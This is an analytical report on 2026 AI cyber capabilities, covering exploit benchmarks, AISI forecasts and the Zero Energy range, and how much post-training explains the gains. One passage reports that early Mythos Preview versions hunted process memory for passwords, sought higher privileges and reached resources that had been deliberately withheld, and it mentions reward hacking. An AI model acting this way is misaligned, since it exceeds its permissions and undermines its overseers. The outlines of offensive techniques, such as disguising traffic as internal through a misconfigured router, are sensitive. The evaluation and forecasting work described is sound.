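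The ExploitGym scores show how much improvement at each step can raise the success rate for a whole exploit. Suppose an exploit takes ten equally hard, independent steps. Opus 4.6's score of 1.7 per cent would mean that it completed each step about 66 per cent of the time. If a better model tripled the odds at each step, as Mythos Preview roughly did on the coding tests, it would complete each step about 86 per cent of the time and the whole exploit about 21 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview scored 17.5 per cent. The estimate changes little with the assumed number of steps, since five steps would give 17 per cent and twenty would give 23 per cent.

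General gains of the size seen in coding could therefore produce the whole ExploitGym jump without any cyber training. On Firefox, the same gains would raise partial successes from 15 per cent to about 51 per cent, short of the actual 84 per cent. But so many of the Firefox successes depended on two flaws that a model could greatly improve its score by learning to handle those two.

Training known to target cyber skills also produces uneven gains. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber improved on GPT-5.5 far more at exploit writing than on CyberGym, although fewer refusals may explain part of the difference. Mythos Preview's gains were uneven, as Millidge says, but either targeted training or general improvement could have caused that.

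### A bigger model and hidden practice

Mythos Preview is also larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that its overall progress was roughly on trend given its size and the time that had passed. He thinks the important change was that Anthropic had worked out how to train such a large model usefully. Its tokens cost five times as much as Opus 4.6's, which suggests that it is much larger but doesn't show its actual size. Millidge guesses that it has 10 to 20 trillion weights.

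A larger model usually knows more and makes fewer mistakes, and both help with a long exploit. But Millidge thinks size played only a minor part, because in his own work he has seen small models reach performance that recently required a trillion weights. Similarly, PrivEsc-LLM easily beat a larger model from the same family that hadn't been trained for the task. These results come from narrow tasks, however, whereas Mythos Preview's exploits combined many techniques.

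The effects of model size and cyber training may also multiply rather than add. If a bigger base model raised the starting success rate on an exploit task from 0.1 to 1 per cent, nearly ten times as many groups of eight attempts would contain a success to learn from. The bigger model would then learn much faster from the same environments. Dividing credit for the final skill between size and the environments would make little sense, because neither would have achieved as much alone.

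General coding environments could have trained hacking skills too. They teach a model to read code and use a debugger, and they reward it for getting past obstacles. Anthropic reports that early versions of Mythos Preview, while doing tasks for staff, sometimes searched the memory of running programs for passwords and tried to gain higher privileges. In several cases they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic had already noticed loosely similar behaviour during training, when the model found unintended ways to earn rewards.

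If any of those shortcuts earned a reward, reinforcement learning would have strengthened a hacking tactic in an environment nobody had labelled as cyber training. Anthropic doesn't claim this happened, and finding a stray password is much easier than exploiting a browser. But the possibility makes it hard to separate coding practice from hacking practice, even for a developer who can inspect every environment.

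### Models trained without cyber tasks

If hacking skill is a by-product, a model that gets better at coding without training on cyber tasks should also get better at exploits, but if the skill depends on targeted training, that model should fall behind, especially at exploits. Anthropic has since released two models that provide evidence on this question.

Claude Opus 4.7 followed Mythos Preview by about a week. Anthropic said the model was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, and that during training the company had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities. These efforts did not make the model clearly worse at cyber tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes its cyber skill as similar to Opus 4.6's. On CyberGym it scored 73.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8, a difference of about ten tasks out of 1,507, which could easily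 be chance.

Coding therefore improved while cyber skill stayed level. Anthropic's efforts may have cancelled a gain that better coding would otherwise have brought, which would fit the by-product account. Or they may have had no effect, in which case the coding gains did not carry over to cyber skill. Telling which happened would require results from a version of Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts, and Anthropic has published none. The 73.8 per cent for Opus 4.6 is a revision of the 67 per cent in the Mythos Preview system card, and it reduces Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym from about 16 points to nine.

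Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a more useful test. Anthropic calls it a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", which is plainer than what it said about Mythos Preview. The natural comparison is with Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, with Fable 5 for general use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5 in general ability and leads on some coding tests, but remains behind Mythos 5 on cyber security.

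The gap lies almost entirely in exploit writing. MindFort, a security company, gives the figures:

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz targets fully exploited | 4 | 13 |
| Full exploits of Firefox 147 | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, average capabilities reached out of 16 | 10.14 | 10.80 |

Opus 5's Firefox score is the best evidence for Anthropic's account. In March, Opus 4.6 almost never wrote a complete exploit. By July, Opus 5, which had no specific cyber training, succeeded about half the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic kept the test the same, general improvement alone can get a model most of the way to Mythos Preview's score.

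Opus 5 was roughly level with Mythos 5 at coding and at finding flaws, but it was worse at producing full exploits. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that it had almost as many partial successes on Firefox as Mythos 5, but its rate of full exploits was only about halfway between Opus 4.8's and Mythos 5's. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, it stayed close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour limit. Millidge's account predicts this kind of shortfall, concentrated in the last and most specialised part of the work.

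SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic says the shortfall was deliberate and came from not training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. This suggests that such training would have reduced the shortfall, and perhaps that Mythos 5 received some. Even if it did, Anthropic could have trained Mythos Preview, an earlier model, differently.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5 and is probably smaller, so its shortfall could come from size. Smaller models may handle ordinary coding but fail at long exploits, which would also fit the widening of the gap between two hours and six. The OSS-Fuzz counts are small, and if the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four and 13 would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Opus 5's training data also included synthetic data from other models. If a Mythos model supplied some of it, Opus 5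 could have gained part of its skill from that data without practising any cyber tasks.

Still, Opus 5 makes it hard to accept either explanation on its own. A developer that trains ever better coding models will also give them considerable hacking skill, whether it wants to or not. Leaving out cyber tasks may limit a model's ability to finish an exploit, but it didn't visibly limit Opus 5's ability to find flaws.

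### Will open models catch up within a year?

Millidge reasoned that if Anthropic's advantage came from its environments and training examples rather than the size of its model, others could recreate it without enormous computing power. He expected developers using existing open models, whose weights anyone can download, to reach a similar level of cyber skill within a year, by about April 2027.

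Other forecasts from the spring covered a similar period. Mowshowitz guessed one to two years for open models and expected flaws to be much harder to find by then. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to 12 months, though their forecast could include closed-weight commercial models.

In December 2026, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said he expected open models to have cyber skills comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. He cited findings from the AI Security Institute that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. Astra came out five months after Mythos Preview and defeated the institute's hardest cyber range, so Haigh's forecast is, if anything,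 more ambitious than Millidge's.

With a typical lag of four to six months, an open model would have reached Mythos Preview's level between August and October 2026. But that lag may not apply to exploit writing, where even Opus 5 trailed Anthropic's best model. The fairest check would be to run an open model on ExploitBench and ExploitGym with the same time limits and scaffold that Mythos Preview had. Reproducing known flaws would be too easy a test, because that skill never set Mythos Preview apart.

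Xiaomi's work supports the prediction about method. Its training made a small open model far better at reproducing flaws, and the pipeline Millidge described is already partly public because the company has released some of its vulnerability tasks. Xiaomi's experiment doesn't show whether the same training can teach a model to exploit flaws as well as trigger them.

Millidge's predicted date could also prove correct even if his explanation is wrong. If the first open model to match Mythos Preview is new and much larger, size may have mattered as much as the environments. His explanation would gain far more support if someone took an open model that already existed in April 2026 and brought it to the same level by training it on cyber tasks.

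## How far have cyber capabilities exceeded what developers and evaluators expected?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the clearest forecasting error when it underestimated how soon models would carry out long attacks without help. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits also arrived several months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI had allowed for fast progress, saying in December 2025 that it was already planning as though each new model could be capable of serious attacks.

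British Prime Minister Andy Burnham took a stronger view in November 2026, saying that frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone expected, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Testing that claim requires expectations recorded before the results came in. In Irregular's tests on real systems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges, and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, solved 63 per cent. On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent. Those gains are fast, but the scores don't show whether anyone had expected less.

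Some recorded expectations are also firmer predictions than others. A forecast with a deadline can prove clearly wrong, but a break from a trend line contradicts a prediction only if someone expected the trend to continue, and a description of one model is not a prediction about the next.

| Date | Who | Expectation or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI | The length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months | AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026 |
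| December 2025 | OpenAI | Any new model could reach its High level of cyber capability | By December 2026, OpenAI had placed two models at Critical, the level above |
| February 2026 | AISI | The length doubles every 4.7 months | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above this trend by May |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 is far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them | Mythos Preview proved highly capable of exploiting flaws in April |
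| Undated | AISI | No publicly released model will solve the Zero Energy range in 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run |

### Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.6

Anthropic's March 2026 statement was consistent with its evidence at the time, since several hundred attempts on Firefox had produced only two working exploits. A month later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 on a related test. Anyone who relied on the March statement for the rest of the spring would have badly underestimated AI's ability to develop exploits.

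However, the statement was about Opus 4.6, and by the time Anthropic published it, staff had been using an early version of a stronger model, Mythos Preview, since 24 February. It is unclear whether the people who wrote the statement had seen that version write exploits, but the company was probably less surprised than the statement's readers.

Two of Anthropic's later remarks about Mythos Preview's cyber skill do not show that the company was surprised by it. Anthropic called the skill a "striking leap", but that compares the model with earlier ones, not with what Anthropic had expected. It also said that it had not explicitly trained the model to have these capabilities, but a developer can foresee a side effect it did not intend. Anthropic's 24-hour internal review does not show whether it expected this much skill at exploiting flaws either, because the review was about the model's general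 capabilities.

### AISI's doubling times

AISI's estimates are closer to real forecasts. The institute measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds about four times in five on tasks that take an expert an hour.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling every eight months. DSIT, the government department responsible for AISI, publicised the figure the following month in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. DSIT also reported that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, and that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time. AISI therefore expected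 rapid progress, but the progress that followed was faster than it expected.

By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. In May it wrote that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "significantly outperformed this trend", according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

The gap between the two estimates grows with time. Doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year (2 to the power 12/8), and doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Over the five months from November to April, it grows by a factor of only 1.5 or 2.1. If the best model in November had a horizon of one hour, the best model in April would have a horizon of about 93 minutes on the first trend and about 125 on the second. One new model would rarely be enough to show which trend was right, but two models landed well above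 both, which was a much bigger departure.

AISI couldn't measure the two models' time horizons precisely because both solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its test suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Their horizons must therefore be longer than those tasks. AISI's chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, shows wide ranges of uncertainty for both models. Without the token limit, AISI said, success rates would be too high to calculate a reliable horizon. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve, so each doubling time applies only to the limit used to measure it.

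Faster progress may not fully explain the February revision. AISI based its new estimate on the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If the November estimate also covered earlier, slower years, the later starting point alone would have shortened the doubling time. METR, a non-profit research group, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks since late 2024. Cyber skill was therefore growing at roughly the same pace as programming skill until February, so there is no sign of a special effect from cyber training.

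AISI has treated its doubling-time estimates as forecasts, although a doubling time summarises past results and a new model can beat the trend without disproving a forecast. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian account of AISI's December statement, reports that progress in 2026 exceeded the institute's forecasts even though it kept raising them. In May, AISI had left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

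The gain extended beyond Anthropic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, and that the institute concluded the recent progress wasn't limited to a single model family.

### Was Mythos Preview really ahead of trend?

Sceptics have argued that Anthropic exaggerated the abilities of Mythos Preview, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched it on many cyber tests. The research organisation Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025.

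Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. At the earlier pace, a model this capable would have appeared around November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Both models were probably ahead of trend, but the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain.

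According to Epoch, the sceptics' comparison of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 was flawed for two reasons. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so any difference between them was hard to see. The gap became visible on harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

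Epoch's index supports AISI's finding, but it isn't independent confirmation because it includes results from AISI's own tests. Most of the index's benchmarks also measure one skill, exploit writing, and much of the jump comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and an Anthropic test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency).

The sceptics have a stronger case on finding flaws. Epoch found that newly recorded serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Those increases coincided with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits. A large search with an older model might also have found many of the flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several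 of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

Several AI tools had already searched curl, a widely used code library, for vulnerabilities before Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools at finding problems. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good, but a library that people have checked so thoroughly may have few flaws left.

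The Decoder reports that in tests by the security company XBOW, Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55 per cent fewer when it could also read the source code. With a 42 per cent reduction, if Opus 4.6 missed half the flaws in a program, Mythos Preview would miss 29 per cent. That is a substantial gain, but judging whether progress in finding flaws was ahead of trend would require comparable results from several earlier models.

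AISI saw a similar split in its tests of Mythos Preview in April. It reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on long simulated attacks. The evidence for an unusual jump is therefore strongest for exploit writing and attacks with many steps.

Epoch drew its trend line after the results were in, so its seven-month figure measures how unusual Mythos Preview was rather than how far off anyone's prediction was.

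### Zero Energy

AISI's prediction about its Zero Energy range is the only firm forecast of the five to fail outright. The institute had already seen Mythos Preview complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended network, and wanted a much harder test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that the new range had no planted route to compromise. AISI wanted to know whether models could find and exploit an unintended one.

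Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Both that article and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* report that AISI expected no publicly released model to complete the range in 2026, but neither says when AISI made the prediction or how confident it was.

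The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research parts of the business each have their own system for managing accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The model starts on a machine with hacking tools but has no login details for the company's network. To succeed, it must recover the hash, or scrambled form, of an administrator's password for the research network. An attacker can use this hash as a credential.

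AISI gave the models this goal and no hints about how to reach it.

| Model | Released | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the per-task limit AISI used when it estimated the doubling times.

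GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate of about 74 to 100 per cent. For GPT-6 Astra, the lower bound is about 72 per cent. Chance therefore can't explain these results, even with so few runs.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The Hungarian news site Qubit reports that the institute thought it might last for months (*Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének, hogy megoldja az eddigi legnehezebb brit*, 2026).

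GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so AISI's prediction was wrong by at least three months. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, about two months after that release. The miss looks worse if AISI made the prediction when it finished building, because it would have been wrong about a model that already existed. If it made the prediction when it began the design, it was forecasting about half a year ahead, which is much harder.

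#### An easier start than AISI intended

A mistake in the range complicates this verdict. AISI intended the models to break into the company's public-facing machines first and then work inwards. But Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected servers directly. In effect, they started with a foothold inside the network, though without a password.

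The forecast was presumably about the range as AISI designed it, and no model has completed that version. Breaking in from outside might have taken longer, cost more or caused some runs to fail. The forecast could still have held for the intended test, but this is a weak defence because the Astra models succeeded in every run from the easier starting position.

The head start can't explain the whole result either. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed every time. The Astra models also had to attack hardened services after getting past the router. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. Mathur says AISI plans to isolate the network better and test models from both outside and inside it. Those tests should show how much the mistake mattered.

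#### Safeguards, defenders and other limits

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyber attacks, so its results show what the models were able to do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for attacks and responding to them, so the test can't show whether either Astra model could have stayed hidden from a competent security team.

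The simulated network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud services or ordinary users. AISI turned off some Windows security features, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login details, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Some of these choices may have made the attack easier.

The disabled safeguards and the lack of active defenders are weaker excuses for the forecast's error than the router mistake. AISI normally tests cyber skill with safeguards off, and its earlier ranges had no active defenders either, so it could account for both conditions in its forecast. AISI's review had not caught the router mistake.

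AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could all improve the results. It also says it had never before seen models do this kind of original security research in its ranges. That may be partly because earlier ranges had built-in attack routes, so models had less need to invent their own.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC thinks the latest models could perhaps break into some real British companies without human help, though such attacks would probably be detectable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation.

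### OpenAI's warning in December 2025

OpenAI had publicly prepared for large gains before any of the 2026 results. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, an increase of about 8.6 times in the odds of success.

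Those percentages may not be success rates for single attempts. Epoch says that OpenAI's usual capture-the-flag test counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If the December figures come from that test, a model that succeeded in 10 per cent of its attempts at a challenge would have about a 72 per cent chance of being credited with solving it. The comparison between the two models would still be fair, because Epoch lists the same version of the test for GPT-5 and all later models.

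OpenAI expected future models to continue on this path and said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" the High level in its safety policy. A model at this level can write working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

Less than four months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. Diario TI notes that OpenAI had placed both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at its Critical level by December 2026. The warning was right about the direction of progress, and it came from a company with direct knowledge of how its models were improving. It is the best evidence that at least one developer expected such progress.

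The warning was not a precise forecast, though. Planning as though every model could reach High would have been a sensible precaution even if OpenAI thought each model had only a small chance of doing so. OpenAI gave no probability or deadline, so slow progress couldn't have proved it wrong. It also made no prediction about Critical, so we don't know whether it expected to reach that level within a year.

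### Whose surprise, and how much came from post-training?

AISI was surprised mainly by how soon models completed longer and harder attacks, which it had expected them to do eventually. The institute had access to frontier models before their release and had already raised its estimates once, so inattention can't explain the Zero Energy result.

Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was what surprised people. In March, Anthropic's best public model was already good at finding flaws but looked clearly weak at writing exploits for them. With Mythos Preview, that weakness was gone by April. Outsiders had good reason to be surprised, but the public record doesn't show that Anthropic was.

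Mythos Preview also provides the best evidence of a link to post-training, because its two checkpoints probably share a base model. On The Last Ones, the later checkpoint succeeded in six of ten runs and the earlier one in three of ten. On Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, the later checkpoint succeeded in three of ten runs and the earlier one in none. Neither difference is convincing alone. If the checkpoints were equally good, combined results at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

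Epoch's index supports this. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of trend, and the later one was about seven months ahead. Since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared within weeks of each other, the two checkpoints differ by roughly four months of normal progress. Mythos Preview may therefore have gained more than half of its lead over the trend between the two checkpoints. This is a rough estimate because the checkpoints were evaluated on different sets of tests and the confidence intervals are wide.

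The other surprises are less clearly linked to post-training. Both models that broke AISI's trend also had new pretraining, so their gains can't be attributed to post-training alone. AISI's doubling times combine models from several developers, built on many different base models. OpenAI didn't say in its December post what caused the rise in its capture-the-flag scores.

The Zero Energy results are no easier to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, but the change between them may include a new base model as well as new post-training. GPT-6.2 Astra then did the same job for 39 per cent of the cost. If the two Astra models share a base, post-training could have made the newer one more efficient, but a faster scaffold or cheaper tokens could also have contributed. To attribute GPT-6 Astra's unexpected success to post-training, AISI would need to run an early checkpoint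 of the model on the same range and see whether it failed.

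## Why do expectations of cyber capability run behind?

Several causes probably combine, and their importance depends on whose expectation fell short. On long attacks, a model that usually fails can start to usually succeed after modest gains in reliability at each step. Outsiders also can't see what a developer has chosen to train. Developers are better placed to forecast gains, because in mathematics they can predict the rest of a reinforcement learning run quite accurately from its early part. But the published tests of such forecasts don't cover hacking.

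### Forecasts based on pretraining compute

For years, the computing power (compute) used in pretraining was a good guide to what a model could do. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a millionfold increase in pretraining compute accounts for much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4. A forecaster who relies on this measure will expect two models built on the same base model to perform equally well, and will miss whatever post-training adds.

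*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much such forecasts leave out. It reviews post-training enhancements, which include fine-tuning but also prompts and scaffolds that leave the weights unchanged. It compares them by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the enhancement.

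For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, while the fine-tuning used only about 0.1 per cent as much compute as Toolformer's pretraining.

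Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The researchers relied on other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Many of the gains were also narrow. The fine-tuning behind InstructGPT improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but it didn't improve results on many other language tests. A forecast based on compute could therefore be about right for a model's general ability but far too low for one skill, such as hacking.

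The review's cost estimates are now out of date, because developers have since spent far more on reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. It also reports that reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, teaching models to reason brought, for a time, gains comparable to those of bigger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost.

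Growth from such a low starting point is easy to miss. If a developer begins at 3.75 per cent and increases its reinforcement learning compute tenfold, its total training compute rises by only a third. Another tenfold increase would more than triple the total. Some developers may already have gone that far. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a secondhand source, reports that the software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

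Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that this growth will soon become impractical. He estimates from the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models that using 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning brings the same benefit as using 100 times as much when the model answers. In October 2025, he concluded in *How well does RL scale?* that extra compute would bring less progress than people might have expected. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o3. The cyber results of 2026 are compatible with Ord's argument, because he expected longer reasoning to keep improving results, and the runs that solved AISI's Zero Energy range were very long.

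OpenAI's models are the best example of gains that a forecast based on pretraining would miss. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the GPT-4o base, so post-training alone drove 18 months of progress. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores nearly tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the claim is right and both models belong to that series, a forecast based on pretraining would have predicted no rise.

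However, there is no sign that any recorded cyber forecast relied on pretraining compute. Relying on it is an easy mistake, but AISI probably didn't make it, because its doubling times came from test results, which already include the effects of post-training. The two models that broke AISI's trend, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, also had new pretraining, which counts against this explanation.

### Small gains over many steps

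A complete attack on The Last Ones, another of AISI's ranges, takes 32 steps. If every step must succeed and the steps are independent, a model that completes each one with probability p completes the attack with probability p³². The table shows this probability and how it changes if the model can recover from errors.

| Success rate per step | No recovery | Repairs half its failures | One retry at each step |
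|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 19% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 72% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | Over 99% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 95 to 98 per cent looks minor on a test of single steps, but it nearly triples the number of attacks the model completes if it can't recover from failed steps.

Recovery can matter even more. If a model notices and repairs a share c of its failures, its success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)c. A model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps on its first try completes 3 per cent of attacks without retries, but 72 per cent if it can retry each failed step once. A test that counted only first tries would show no progress. Recovery also makes the sudden rise happen at a lower level of skill. With one retry per step, raising the first-try success rate from 70 to 90 per cent increases the share of attacks completed from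 5 to 72 per cent. Some failures, such as one that locks the attacker out, allow no retry.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to calculate how long a task a model can complete. With no recovery, the number of steps H that it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 90 per cent reliable at each step has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99 per cent reliability, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, about 693. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point of reliability per step but lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

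Real models depart from this formula because their error rates change as they work. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per step, its chance of having made no mistakes would have dropped below half only at turn 69.

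One reason was that mistakes led to more mistakes. Models made more new errors when the record of their earlier turns contained planted ones. Larger models were no better at resisting this, but models that reason before they answer did resist it. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in a single reply, whereas its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. Some of that gain comes from the extra computation R1 spends on reasoning, but the gain still shows that a model can get much further after post-training than its score on a single step would suggest.

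If compounding causes the surprises, scores on single steps should rise smoothly while the share of complete attacks jumps. This explanation best fits forecasts about finishing a whole task, such as AISI's prediction that no publicly released model would solve Zero Energy in 2026. It is less helpful for AISI's doubling times, which are based on task length and so already include the effect of compounding. A model beats that trend only if its error rate falls faster than before.

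Even with compounding, the Zero Energy result reflects a very large gain in reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. On an attack as long as The Last Ones, if a model couldn't recover from errors, going from 5 to 90 per cent success would mean raising its success rate per step from 91.1 to 99.7 per cent, or making about 27 times fewer errors.

A single obstacle may explain this better than compounding. AISI planted no route through Zero Energy, so a model would always fail if it couldn't find one, but might nearly always succeed if it could. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, cites evidence that failures cluster at a particular stage. If all of Sol's runs stopped at the same point, that would be strong evidence against compounding.

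### Training choices that outsiders can't see

A trend in test scores reflects what developers chose to train in the past. If a developer decides to build thousands of cyber environments, the trend can't reflect that decision until someone tests the resulting model.

Even a modest change in the training material can affect whether a model gets better or worse at a task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. When given many attempts at CodeContests, a set of programming problems, one copy solved more than the starting model and the other solved fewer. An outsider who knew only the model's size and the amount of training could not have predicted which result to expect.

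Published training figures cover only part of a developer's effort. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development compute at three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer's decisions can also slow progress in ways that can't be predicted from a trend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held back some of its larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra while it improved security, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

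If hidden training choices are the main reason expectations run behind, gains should be concentrated in the skills a developer chose to train, and the developer should be less surprised than everyone else. Anthropic's March 2026 statement about Opus 4.6 fits this well, because the company's staff already had an early version of Mythos Preview when outsiders read the statement. Opus 5 also fits, because it lagged at writing exploits after Anthropic chose not to train it directly on offensive cyber tasks.

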